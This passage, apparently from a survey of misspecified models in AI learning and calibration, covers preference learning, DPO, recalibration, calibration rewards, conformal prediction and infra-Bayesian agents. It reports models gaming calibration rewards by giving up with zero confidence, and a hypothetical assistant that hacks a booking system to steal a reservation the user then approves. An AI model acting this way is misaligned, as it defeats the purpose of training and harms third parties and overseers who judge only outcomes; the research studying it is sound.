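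They also collected data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate the players, then inferred the pad's location from the network's play using a series of models, from one that assumed near-perfect play to the imitation network itself. As the models became more humanlike, the error in the pad's location fell, and small errors in the model never caused large ones in the location. This is encouraging, but the pad's location was the only unknown number in the test, and the researchers improved the model by mixing in the correct one, which nobody could do in practice.

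Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness and excessive optimism. An agent that made the common assumption that these people were noisily rational could end up with worse beliefs than if it had ignored their behaviour. An agent that assumed the right type of bias did better, even if it got the strength wrong. Bias can even be informative when the agent models it correctly. For example, a far-sighted driver might merge in the same way whether or not she likes speed, while a short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake and so reveals her preference.

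### Learning from comparisons

Language models also learn from people's choices. Typically, raters compare two answers to the same question, and a network called a reward model learns a score r for each answer so that

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The *Bradley–Terry model* is noisy rationality with two options and β equal to 1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls it a useful approximation that often works well. Recent research has identified errors that more data of the same kind won't correct.

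An agent's model of the people it learns from can be wrong when raters disagree. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, so its average win rate is 70%. If raters see every pair equally often, the reward model gives B the highest score and predicts that most raters prefer B to A, when 60% prefer A. *AllotNet* (2026) cites a general result of this kind by Siththaranjan and others, and warns that the winner can be an option that harms a minority. The developer can't recover the two groups from the data either. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that comparisons of two answers don't identify hidden types of rater, and that doing so takes rankings of three or more.

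The learned ranking can also be wrong when every rater fits the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) study direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They prove that DPO finds the best-fitting rewards that the language model can express, with each pair weighted by how often raters compare it. In their example, three answers have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, but the model has only one adjustable number, α, and can express only rewards of the form α, −α and 0. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third answers, the best fit is an α of about 1, which ranks the second answer lowest although it is the best. If most comparisons are between the first two answers, α is negative and the second answer correctly ranks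 highest. The ranking therefore depends on which pairs the developer collected.

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee add extra adjustable numbers during training so that the model can fit the true rewards. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on general preference data, this method raised its accuracy on a test of academic questions from 25% to 39%, while ordinary DPO raised it to 27%.

Raters may not have stable preferences to learn. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose between AI answers, then secretly presented the answer they had rejected as their choice. Participants failed to notice in 91% of 200 cases, and often justified the choice they hadn't made. The swap came after the choice, so this doesn't show that 91% of ratings are unreliable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that models like Bradley–Terry can't distinguish a rater with no real opinion,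 or one swayed by wording, from a rater with a genuine but variable preference.

Wu also trained reward models on data with some labels reversed at random. Reversing about a sixth of the labels for a small model, or a third for a larger one, halved the average difference between the scores of good and bad answers but hardly changed how often the model picked the right one. Good calibration partly explains the smaller difference. If raters split 95 to 5 and a sixth of the labels are reversed, the split becomes about 80 to 20, and a well-fitted model should roughly halve the difference in scores. Reversing the labels of the closest pairs, a less random kind of error, did much more damage. With half of all labels reversed, choosing the highest-scoring of up to 64 answers was no better than choosing at random, yet the reward model's score for the chosen answer kept rising as the number of candidates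 grew.

Another approach is to train people to choose the way the model assumes they do. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, had people compare clips of a vehicle in a simple game. Someone who adds up the points so far will prefer a clip of the vehicle collecting a coin to one of it driving efficiently towards a far more valuable goal, while someone who judges the quality of the decisions will prefer the second clip. Training people to use either rule made their choices fit that rule better, but only training them to judge decisions clearly improved what the algorithm learned. When people then moved to a different game, only those trained to add up points kept to their rule. The researchers suspect the others were tired from using the decision rule, which was harder.

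People also change as they learn, and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the usual assumption that their way of choosing stays fixed. But a better model of choice doesn't help if people can't see what they are approving. In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind gives the example of an assistant that can't find a free table at a restaurant, so it hacks the booking system to replace someone else's reservation. The user sees only the reservation and approves. Dragan recommends that AI systems keep track of their uncertainty about what people want instead of settling on one estimate. This helps when the feedback fits several explanations, such as when a user may like an answer for its content or for its emojis, but not when the feedback is systematically biased, because each approval then makes the system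 more certain of the wrong goal.

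## What reduces miscalibration?

The easiest way to reduce miscalibration is *recalibration*, which adjusts an agent's probabilities with a formula fitted to its record of past answers. It can remove most of an agent's overconfidence, but a single formula does little to separate the agent's right answers from its wrong ones. Training an agent to state honest confidence can do both, provided the agent can't get more reward by giving up. Neither method is reliable on problems unlike those in the record.

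### Rescaling the probabilities

*Temperature scaling* raises all of a model's probabilities to the same power β, then rescales them so that they add up to 1:

new probability of answer k = p_k^β / (the sum of p_j^β over all answers j)

The temperature is 1/β. A β below 1 moves the probabilities closer together, and a β above 1 moves them apart.

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions with 90% confidence but is right only 75% of the time. Its odds are 9 to 1 and should be 3 to 1. Since 3 is the square root of 9, a β of 0.5 corrects them. The same β applies at every level of confidence, so it also turns 99% into 91% and 60% into 55%, which may or may not be the right corrections for those answers.

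Developers usually choose the β that gives the lowest average log loss on answered questions held out of training. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that at this β the model's average surprise equals the average surprise expected under its adjusted probabilities. A recalibrated model therefore always passes the surprise test on the questions used to choose β, so passing there is no evidence that the model is sound.

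Fitting β to a small record can make miscalibration worse. The model in the example has about a 6% chance of getting ten questions in a row right. If that happens, log loss keeps falling as β rises, and the fitted model becomes certain of every answer. Mattei and Loureiro suggest capping β at 1 so that the adjustment can never raise confidence.

The idea behind temperature scaling has been traced to David Cox, who used it in 1958 to test whether probabilities were calibrated. The method became popular after *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that the deep networks of the time were much more overconfident than older ones. The paper compared several corrections, and temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number, was often the most effective.

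Temperature scaling always leaves a yes-or-no forecast of 50% at 50%, so it can't help a forecaster who says 50% about events that happen 30% of the time. Platt scaling also adds a shift. In the version that forecasters use, it works on the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)):

new log odds = a × old log odds + b

With a = 1 and b = −0.85, a forecast of 50% becomes 30% and a forecast of 80% becomes 63%.

As with the coding agents' estimates, Platt scaling with a positive slope a leaves AUROC unchanged. Temperature scaling never changes the order of the answers to a question, so accuracy stays the same. With three or more answers per question, temperature scaling can slightly change how the questions rank by the model's confidence.

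Guo and colleagues assume that future cases come from the same distribution as the record. Suppose the model whose 90% answers were right 75% of the time moves on to harder questions, where those answers are right only 60% of the time. The correction still turns 90% into 75%, so the model is overconfident by 15 points. If the developer instead releases a new version that is already calibrated, the old correction makes it underconfident by 15 points.

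### Separate corrections for AI forecasts

A forecaster may need different corrections for different kinds of question. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, built an agent that searches the web and, after each search, updates a probability and a written summary of the evidence. Its questions came from the nine sources that ForecastBench uses. The agent tended to be overconfident about questions from the prediction market Polymarket and underconfident about those from the data service DBnomics. Murphy therefore gave each source s its own offset:

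new log odds = a × old log odds + b + δ_s

If a is 1, b is 0 and the offsets for two sources are −0.5 and +0.5, a forecast of 80% becomes 71% for the first source and 87% for the second. Offsets can therefore improve discrimination as well as calibration, because they use information about where a question came from to separate forecasts that were equal. A penalty on large offsets stops sources with few questions from getting extreme corrections.

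The gains were small. Murphy measured them on the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so always forecasting 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. In preliminary tests with the model Kimi K2.5, a single correction added 1.5 points and separate corrections added 1.8. When the agent could also see the crowd's forecast, which already contains a lot of information, the gains were 0.7 and 1.0. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, Murphy found no clear overall gain.

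Even these figures may overstate the benefit of the correction, because Murphy corrected each forecast using a formula fitted to all the others, which could include forecasts of the same question for a different date.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Recalibration leaves the agent itself unchanged. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead change how a model learns, by adding a penalty for miscalibration to the usual reward for right answers. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model also analyses its uncertainty and states a confidence q. It then receives

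reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score for that answer.

If the answer has a probability p of being right, its expected Brier score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), as for any forecast. The expected reward is therefore

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

The expected score is highest when q = p, so the model does best by reporting its confidence honestly, which gives an expected score of p². Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.64, and one with a 20% chance has an expected score of 0.04.

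Training needs a reward for correct answers as well as the Brier penalty. With the penalty alone, a model that states its true probability p of being right has an expected reward of −p(1 − p). This is highest, at zero, both when the answer is certain to be right and when it is certain to be wrong. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier penalty alone, it gave empty or trivial answers with zero stated confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero.

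A logarithmic penalty can cause the same problem even with the reward for being right. The honest model then expects

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

At p = 0.2, this is 0.2 − 0.5, or −0.30. The model would earn more by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns 0.

Damani and colleagues tested this with a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. It could also name an option that didn't exist. When trained with the logarithmic penalty, it named a nonexistent option with zero confidence almost every time, so it was perfectly calibrated but never right. With the Brier penalty, it was right 34% of the time and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02.

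The collapse isn't inevitable. With the logarithmic penalty, the model answered 59.5% of a set of factual questions correctly, compared with 62.1% with the Brier penalty.

### How much RLCR improves

These factual questions came from HotpotQA, where answering usually requires combining facts from two paragraphs. Damani and colleagues removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the training questions, so that the training set would include questions the model couldn't answer reliably. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with and without the calibration reward, and trained a second model to judge the answers of the version trained without it.

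| | Ordinary training | Ordinary training plus a second model | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: accuracy | 63.0% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| HotpotQA: ECE | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA: AUROC | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Six other question sets: accuracy | 53.9% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Six other question sets: ECE | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Six other question sets: AUROC | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.68 |

Most of the improvement came from the reward, not the written analysis. Asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis.

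The rise in AUROC shows that RLCR did more than rescale the stated confidence, which had carried no information about which answers were right. But the ordinary model's token probabilities already carried some of that information. Averaged over each answer, they had an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA, slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence. Their ECE was 0.36, though recalibration could probably have removed much of that error. RLCR had a clearer advantage on the other six question sets, where the token probabilities had an AUROC of only 0.60.

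RLCR's calibration was still much worse on those six question sets than on HotpotQA. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on maths and found no consistent drop in calibration on other subjects. RLCR had an ECE of 0.16 to 0.29 on maths and 0.20 to 0.28 on the other subjects, where ordinary training had 0.48 to 0.53. But RLCR was less accurate on maths than ordinary training, by about 7 points for one model and about 2 points or less for the other two.

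Lee and Lee's own method lowered the ECE on other subjects to between 0.16 and 0.19. The model outputs a second confidence, which is for its reasoning. The method penalizes any gap between the two confidences when the answer is right, and high confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong.

This probably works partly by lowering confidence in general. Whenever the model is unsure, lowering both numbers reduces the expected penalty, so the best confidence to report is below the model's actual confidence. For example, if both penalties had a weight of 1, a model with a 50% chance of being right would minimize its expected penalty by reporting 40%. That helps an overconfident model without giving it new information. On the other subjects, AUROC was the same as with RLCR for two of the models and rose from 0.66 to 0.69 for the third.

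### Rewards that pay for giving up

Damani and colleagues saw a model exploit a combined reward only in their guessing game. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, also saw this happen on ordinary questions. They trained the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 with several rewards, using a similar version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs. The table shows the model's accuracy.

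| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Correctness minus the Brier penalty | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| Correctness minus the logarithmic penalty | 20% | 6% | 2% |

With a doubled Brier penalty, a model that honestly reports its chance p of being right has an expected reward of p − 2p(1 − p), or p(2p − 1). This is negative when p is below one half, so the model does better by giving up on those questions. With the logarithmic penalty, giving up is better below about 65%. The results fit this account, since the doubled penalty cut accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. Late in training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with zero confidence.

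These rewards score a false answer with zero confidence as highly as "Unknown", although a user might welcome "Unknown" from a model that has little chance of being right. They also make the model give up on questions it would often have answered correctly. Both rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero on one set of maths problems, but the doubled Brier penalty did no visible harm on another.

Tan and colleagues work out which rewards avoid the problem. Let f(q) be the reward for a right answer with confidence q, and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. The reward is safe if there is some function k(q), never negative, such that

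- as q rises, f rises at the rate (1 − q)k(q) and g falls at the rate q × k(q)
- as q approaches zero, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one

The first condition makes honesty the best policy. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward changes with q at the rate

p(1 − q)k(q) − (1 − p)q × k(q) = (p − q)k(q)

It therefore rises until q reaches p and falls afterwards. The second condition makes being right worthwhile. The gap between f and g grows at the rate k(q), so if it isn't negative at zero confidence, it never becomes negative.

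The ordinary Brier penalty narrowly passes, because right and wrong answers both earn 0 at zero confidence. Doubling the penalty fails, because a right answer at zero confidence then earns −1 while a wrong one earns 0. Rewarding correctness alone, which makes k zero everywhere, also passes, but it gives the model no reason to report its confidence honestly. If k is always positive, the model maximizes its expected reward only by reporting its confidence honestly.

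Tan and colleagues also prove that every safe reward is equivalent to applying Kalai and colleagues' penalty rule across a range of confidence thresholds, sometimes with an extra reward for being right. A model trained this way doesn't need a threshold in its prompt, because it states its confidence and users can compare that with their own threshold.

Training with a safe reward can still produce a worse model. One of the safe rewards that Tan and colleagues tested punishes overconfidence especially severely. The model trained with it solved 33% of the easier problems in one maths set, compared with 53% for the model rewarded only for correctness. Their theorem describes the best possible behaviour under a reward, but training may not find that behaviour.

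### Predicting how a whole task will end

For an agent that takes many steps, an estimate of the chance that the whole task will succeed is more useful than confidence in the current step. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained agents to state this estimate with every action. The agent attempted each training task six times, and after each attempt Hathidara scored every estimate it had stated against the final result. Most of the tests used Qwen2.5-7B in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks.

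Before training, the agent succeeded in 20% of its attempts, and its confidence averaged 48%. Training with any of four versions of the reward reduced its ECE from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, while its success rate stayed about the same. Much of this improvement came from the agent learning that it usually fails, and its average confidence fell to between 8 and 16%. Only 6% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, so an agent that always reported 6% confidence would have had an ECE near zero.

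The agent also learned something about individual tasks. In the first three steps of each attempt, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the tenth of those steps where the agent was most confident, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. Training that rewarded only the correct format produced no such gain.

Hathidara then separated two skills that the overall AUROC combines: recognising which tasks are hard and recognising which attempts are going badly. Training improved the recognition of hard tasks. At the first step, before the agent had seen the result of any action, AUROC rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. But when Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, training made no clear difference.

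Training in TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, improved comparisons between attempts at the same task, but only in the early steps. An agent trained this way could help a user decide at the start which tasks to hand to a person. There is less evidence that it would notice when an attempt that began well had gone wrong.

Hathidara trained the agents separately for each environment, so these results don't show that the skill carries over to new ones. A low average confidence learned on hard tasks would also make an agent underconfident on easier ones.

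### Sets of answers with a guarantee

*Conformal prediction* gives a set of answers instead of a probability, and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. It needs a record of n past cases and a score that is high when an answer fits the model's predictions badly, such as 1 minus the probability that the model gave the answer. In the standard rule, as *Multi-Scale Conformal Prediction* (2025) presents it, each possible answer y to a new question gets the value

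v(y) = (1 + the number of past right answers with a score at least as high as y's) / (n + 1)

The set contains every answer for which v(y) is greater than α, the error rate that the user will accept.

Suppose the record has 19 questions and the user accepts errors 10% of the time. An answer then stays in the set if the model gave at least two of the 19 past right answers an equal or lower probability. If the second-lowest of those 19 probabilities was 15%, the set contains every new answer with a probability of at least 15%. If the model gives four answers to a new question probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%, the set contains the first two. If it gives one answer 97%, the set contains only that answer.

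The guarantee requires the past and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the cases is equally likely. If there are no ties, the score of the right answer in the new case is then equally likely to have any rank among the 20 scores. The set misses the right answer only if that score is one of the two highest, which happens 10% of the time.

This argument assumes nothing about the model, so the guarantee holds even if the model's hypothesis class excludes the truth. A bad model produces larger sets. If it assigns 25% to each of the four answers every time, the set always contains all four, so it includes the right answer but doesn't narrow the choice. Conformal prediction turns the model's scores into sets with a known error rate, but it adds no information about the answers.

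The guarantee also holds only on average. A 90% guarantee allows sets that are always right for nine-tenths of patients and always wrong for the rest. Barber, Candès and colleagues note in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) that an exact guarantee for each individual case is impossible without assumptions about the data. The average is also taken over the different records of past questions that could have been collected. The true coverage for a particular record typically differs from 90% by 6 or 7 points with 19 past questions, and by about 1 point with 1,000.

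*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out that exchangeability excludes many changes over time or between environments that are common in practice. If new questions are harder and the model assigns the right answer a probability below the old cutoff of 15% on three questions in ten, the sets contain the right answer only 70% of the time. An agent can cause such a change itself when a new policy leads it into situations its old behaviour never produced. For example, a record of the commuter's mornings on the ring road can't provide a guarantee for his first drive over the bridge.

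## How can an agent act well when its model may be wrong?

An agent that is part of the world can't hold an exact model of it, so it needs a way to choose actions while expecting all its hypotheses to be false. SafeBayes and best-mixture learning change what a learner believes. An agent can also keep its beliefs but act on them more cautiously or, when they fit the data badly, let someone else decide what to do.

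### The worst expected result

Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed *infra-Bayesianism* for agents whose models may be wrong. As Kosoy explained on the podcast AXRP (2021), each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The set is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of any two of its members. The agent assigns no probabilities to the members of a set, a state that economists call *Knightian uncertainty*. It picks the action whose lowest expected payoff across the set's members is highest.

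Suppose a delivery robot can take the main road, which always earns $50, or a shortcut, which earns $100 if a gate is open and nothing if it is closed. The robot knows only that the gate is open between 40% and 80% of the time. A Bayesian robot that considers every value in that range equally likely expects $60 from the shortcut and takes it. An infra-Bayesian robot values the shortcut at $40, its expected payoff if the gate is open 40% of the time, and takes the main road. If the robots learned that the gate is open at least 55% of the time, both would take the shortcut.

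An agent usually has several hypotheses, each with an ordinary prior probability:

value of an action = the sum over hypotheses of (probability of the hypothesis) × (lowest expected payoff within it)

Bayesian expected value is the special case in which every set contains one distribution.

### How a partial description can be true

Kosoy gives the example of an endless sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 0 and the odd-numbered bits follow a pattern too complex for the agent to compute. A complete hypothesis must give a probability for every bit, so every complete hypothesis that the agent can compute is wrong about the odd bits. But the agent can still hold the hypothesis that the even bits are 0. This hypothesis is the set of all distributions in which the even bits are 0, whatever probabilities they assign to the odd bits, and it contains the true distribution.

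A Bayesian can't get the same effect by spreading probability over the set. Averaging the set's members gives a single distribution that makes a definite prediction about each odd bit, and the Bayesian will bet on that prediction if the odds look good.

Acting on its own probabilities is dangerous for an agent when somebody else picks the bets. Suppose a quizmaster has two yes-or-no questions and asks the agent one of them each round. The agent thinks yes and no are equally likely for each question. A right guess wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1, so the agent expects to gain 5 cents on either question. But the quizmaster knows the answers and can predict the agent's guesses. The agent would guess both correctly only a quarter of the time, so in three-quarters of the rounds the quizmaster can pick a question that the agent will get wrong. The agent then loses an average of 47.5 cents a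 round.

An infra-Bayesian agent can leave open how the quizmaster picks questions. Every guess then loses money in the worst case, so the agent declines to play. A Bayesian could also learn to decline, but only if its hypotheses allowed for a quizmaster who picks questions this way.

### Updating without abandoning a plan

An agent can abandon a good plan if it updates a set of distributions in the obvious way, by applying Bayes' rule to each one. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Diffractor (Appel's pen name) and Vanessa, gives an example. An agent sees a fair coin land, says "heads" or "tails", and gets a reward that depends on which of two games it is playing. The agent assigns no probabilities to the two games.

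- In the first game, it gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 for naming the other.
- In the second game, it gets 0.5 after tails whatever it says. After heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

The agent should say "tails" after tails, which helps in the first game and does no harm in the second. If it also says "tails" after heads, it expects 0.5 in the first game and 0.75 in the second. If it says "heads" after heads, it expects 1 in the first and 0.25 in the second. Always saying "tails" has the better worst case, 0.5 rather than 0.25, so the agent chooses that plan.

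Now the coin lands heads. If the agent forgets about tails, each answer earns 1 in one game and 0 in the other. Both answers have a worst result of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to keep to its plan. The infra-Bayesian update prevents this by carrying forward what the agent expected to earn from tails, which was 0.5 in the first game and 0.25 in the second.

| Answer after heads | First game | Second game | Worst |
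|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 | 0.25 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

The agent stores a weight and a constant with each distribution. After an observation, it multiplies the weight by the probability that the distribution gave that observation, and adds to the constant the payoff it expected from the branches that didn't happen. If the set of distributions has only one member, the constant adds the same amount to the value of every action, so the agent behaves like an ordinary Bayesian.

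### Learning agents and a trap

In May 2026, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues presented the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. They tested it mainly on *bandits*, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses between levers, or arms, that pay out with unknown probabilities. When given a single distribution, the agent made exactly the same choices as a Bayesian agent.

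In one test, the first arm gave a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities could change at every step, possibly in ways that hurt the agent, so past rewards didn't reliably predict future ones. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guaranteed an average reward of at least 0.4. At worst, it would average 0.3 less per pull than the better arm, while an agent that always chose the first arm could average 0.5 less. But each Bayesian agent in this comparison was certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm.

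In a second test, one arm paid 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent had to learn which was which. In "risky" worlds, the better-paying arm also had a small chance of losing 1,000. The reported results imply that each run lasted 100 pulls and that this chance was 1% per pull, which makes the arm's average loss 9.3 per pull. The Bayesian agents started with a probability that their world was risky, but the infra-Bayesian agent had none. Regret in the table is the total expected loss compared with an agent that knew everything about its world.

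| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

These Bayesian agents always chose the action with the highest expected payoff. Others used Thompson sampling, which picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts on it. Thompson sampling hardly helped when the prior was wrong, and the median regret of those agents was 595.

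The infra-Bayesian agent's caution greatly reduced its reward when most worlds were safe. Its median regret of 39.6 means that it chose the worse arm on 99 of 100 pulls, earning 0.3 per pull when it could have earned 0.7. The Bayesian agent did better on average even counting its rare disasters, because regret in a risky world is at most 960. If 1% of worlds are risky, they add less than 10 to its average regret.

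The experiment is better evidence about bad priors than about misspecification. The Bayesian agent's hypotheses included risky worlds, so the truth was in its class, but its prior gave them far too little weight. The prior also had to be very wrong to cause this damage. Once the agent knows which arm gives a reward more often, it expects a reward of 0.7 − 10r from that arm, where r is its probability that the world is risky. It therefore avoids the arm whenever r is above 4%.

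Aryal and colleagues also tested their agent on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $10 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave behind an open box containing $1. Taking only the closed box pays more on average if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time, and the agent switched to doing so at that accuracy. Kosoy regards such problems as cases of misspecification, because an agent can't hold an exact model of something that predicts it. But this agent already knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

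### Caution that depends on the record

Lanzani, in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, studies an agent that becomes cautious only if its models predict badly. The agent updates its probabilities for its hypotheses by Bayes' rule, but values each action as if an opponent could change the hypotheses at a cost:

value of an action = the average over hypotheses q of the minimum over distributions p of [ expected payoff under p + KL(p‖q)/λ ]

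The number λ measures the agent's concern about misspecification. When λ is close to zero, changing a hypothesis carries a very large penalty, and the value is close to the ordinary expected payoff. When λ is very large, the value is close to the worst payoff that the hypotheses allow.

A learner is certain that a fair coin lands heads 60% of the time, because 0.5 is not among its hypotheses. It can choose between 55 cents and a ticket that pays $1 on heads. It values the ticket at 59 cents if λ is 0.1, 48 cents if λ is 1, and 9 cents if λ is 10, so it chooses the ticket only in the first case.

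Lanzani's agent sets λ from its record:

λ = (log-likelihood ratio) / (c × number of observations)

The log-likelihood ratio is the logarithm of how many times more probable the data are under the best of a wide range of alternatives than under the best of the agent's own hypotheses. Its average per observation approaches the KL divergence of the best-fitting hypothesis from the truth. The constant c sets how much misfit the agent tolerates. For the learner with the coin, the divergence is about 0.02 nats, so if c is 0.02, λ settles near 1 and the learner takes the 55 cents. An ordinary Bayesian with the same hypotheses buys the ticket every time and averages 50 cents. If the coin really landed heads 60% of the time, λ would fall to zero, and Lanzani's agent would buy the ticket too.

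Lanzani proves that this rule has two properties when c is small enough for the problem at hand. First, in the long run the agent earns at least as much as it could guarantee against every possible outcome, minus a margin that can be made as small as you like. Second, if its model is nearly right, the agent does almost no worse than a correctly specified Bayesian might. The comparison is with what that Bayesian might earn because even it can get stuck with false beliefs about actions it never tries. Maximizing ordinary expected value lacks the first property, as the ticket example shows, and always assuming the worst lacks the second.

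The way λ responds to evidence also determines where the agent can settle if its models never fully explain what it sees:

- If λ responds much more weakly than under this rule, the agent can settle only on a Berk-Nash equilibrium, as if it had no concern.
- If λ responds much more strongly, the agent ends up choosing by the worst case.
- Under the rule itself, the agent acts on its best-fitting hypotheses, with a lasting caution that depends on how badly they fit.

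The agent may also never settle on one action. In one of Lanzani's examples, a central bank doesn't realise that an aggressive monetary policy makes inflation more variable. Its model fits the results of a conservative policy well, so its concern that the model is wrong fades and it tries the aggressive policy. The model fits those results badly, so its concern rises and it goes back. The monopolist with two prices would also keep switching, but less often. If c is 0.5, in the equilibrium mix it charges the wrong price in about one period in 130, instead of one in 36.

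Caution about its model doesn't always move an agent towards the right action. It helps a taxpayer who works too much because she mistakes her average tax rate for her marginal one. Earning more exposes her more to tax bills she can't fully explain, so caution leads her to work less. But Lanzani also describes a buyer who doesn't realise that sellers with better goods ask for more, and so bids too low. Caution makes buying look riskier, which can lower the bid further.

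The rule also can't help an agent whose false model fits perfectly. The worker who overrates her ability correctly forecasts her output at the effort she settles on, so her λ falls to zero and she keeps working too little.

Lanzani's agent considers only the payoff from its next action. An agent that used the same criterion to plan ahead could make plans that it would later prefer to abandon. The infra-Bayesian update was designed to solve this problem.

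### Asking for help

Both kinds of caution work only if the agent has an acceptable safe action. Asking someone can give the agent a better option, but an agent that plans for the worst case may refuse to give up any reward for advice.

Suppose an infra-Bayesian agent in the trap experiment knows which arm pays more often, and can pay a fee of 1 to find out whether its world is risky. If it doesn't ask, it uses the other arm and expects 30 over 100 pulls. If it asks, it expects 69 in a safe world and 29 in a risky one. Asking lowers its worst case from 30 to 29, so it doesn't ask. A Bayesian agent that gives a risky world a 50% probability would pay up to 20 for the same answer. The infra-Bayesian agent would pay up to 4 if it gave a 10% prior probability to the hypothesis that the world is safe, and 90% to the set that allows either kind of world.

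An agent can instead ask a question whenever its models fit badly, even if the question has little value under those models. Milli and colleagues' robot does something similar: it obeys its owner once too many of her orders make no sense under its model of her preferences. An agent could also use Lanzani's log-likelihood ratio to decide when to ask, but this wouldn't work if its false model fit perfectly.

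Deferring also has drawbacks. The person may be wrong more often than the agent, and under a strict test, such as Kim and colleagues' certificate for planners, the agent leaves most decisions to someone else.

### Objections to worst-case rules

Infra-Bayesian agents assume the worst only within each hypothesis and still weigh the hypotheses by their probabilities. This is the usual reply to the common objection that an agent that plans for the worst will be too timid to do anything useful. Suppose the delivery robot gives 90% to the hypothesis that the gate is open 60% of the time, and 10% to the hypothesis that it knows nothing about the gate. The short cut is worth 0.9 × $60 + 0.1 × $0 = $54, so the robot takes it. Possibilities that are equally bad whatever the robot does, such as a meteor strike, don't affect its choice.

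This reply weakens one of the main arguments for using sets, that the agent doesn't have to choose a precise prior. If the second hypothesis had a probability of 20%, the short cut would be worth $48 and the robot would take the main road. In the trap experiment, the agent's caution hurt its performance so much because it had no probabilities for safe and risky worlds. Lanzani's rule is a different reply, since the agent grows less cautious when its models predict well. But the agent needs enough data first, and the first catastrophe may come before the data reveal any misfit.

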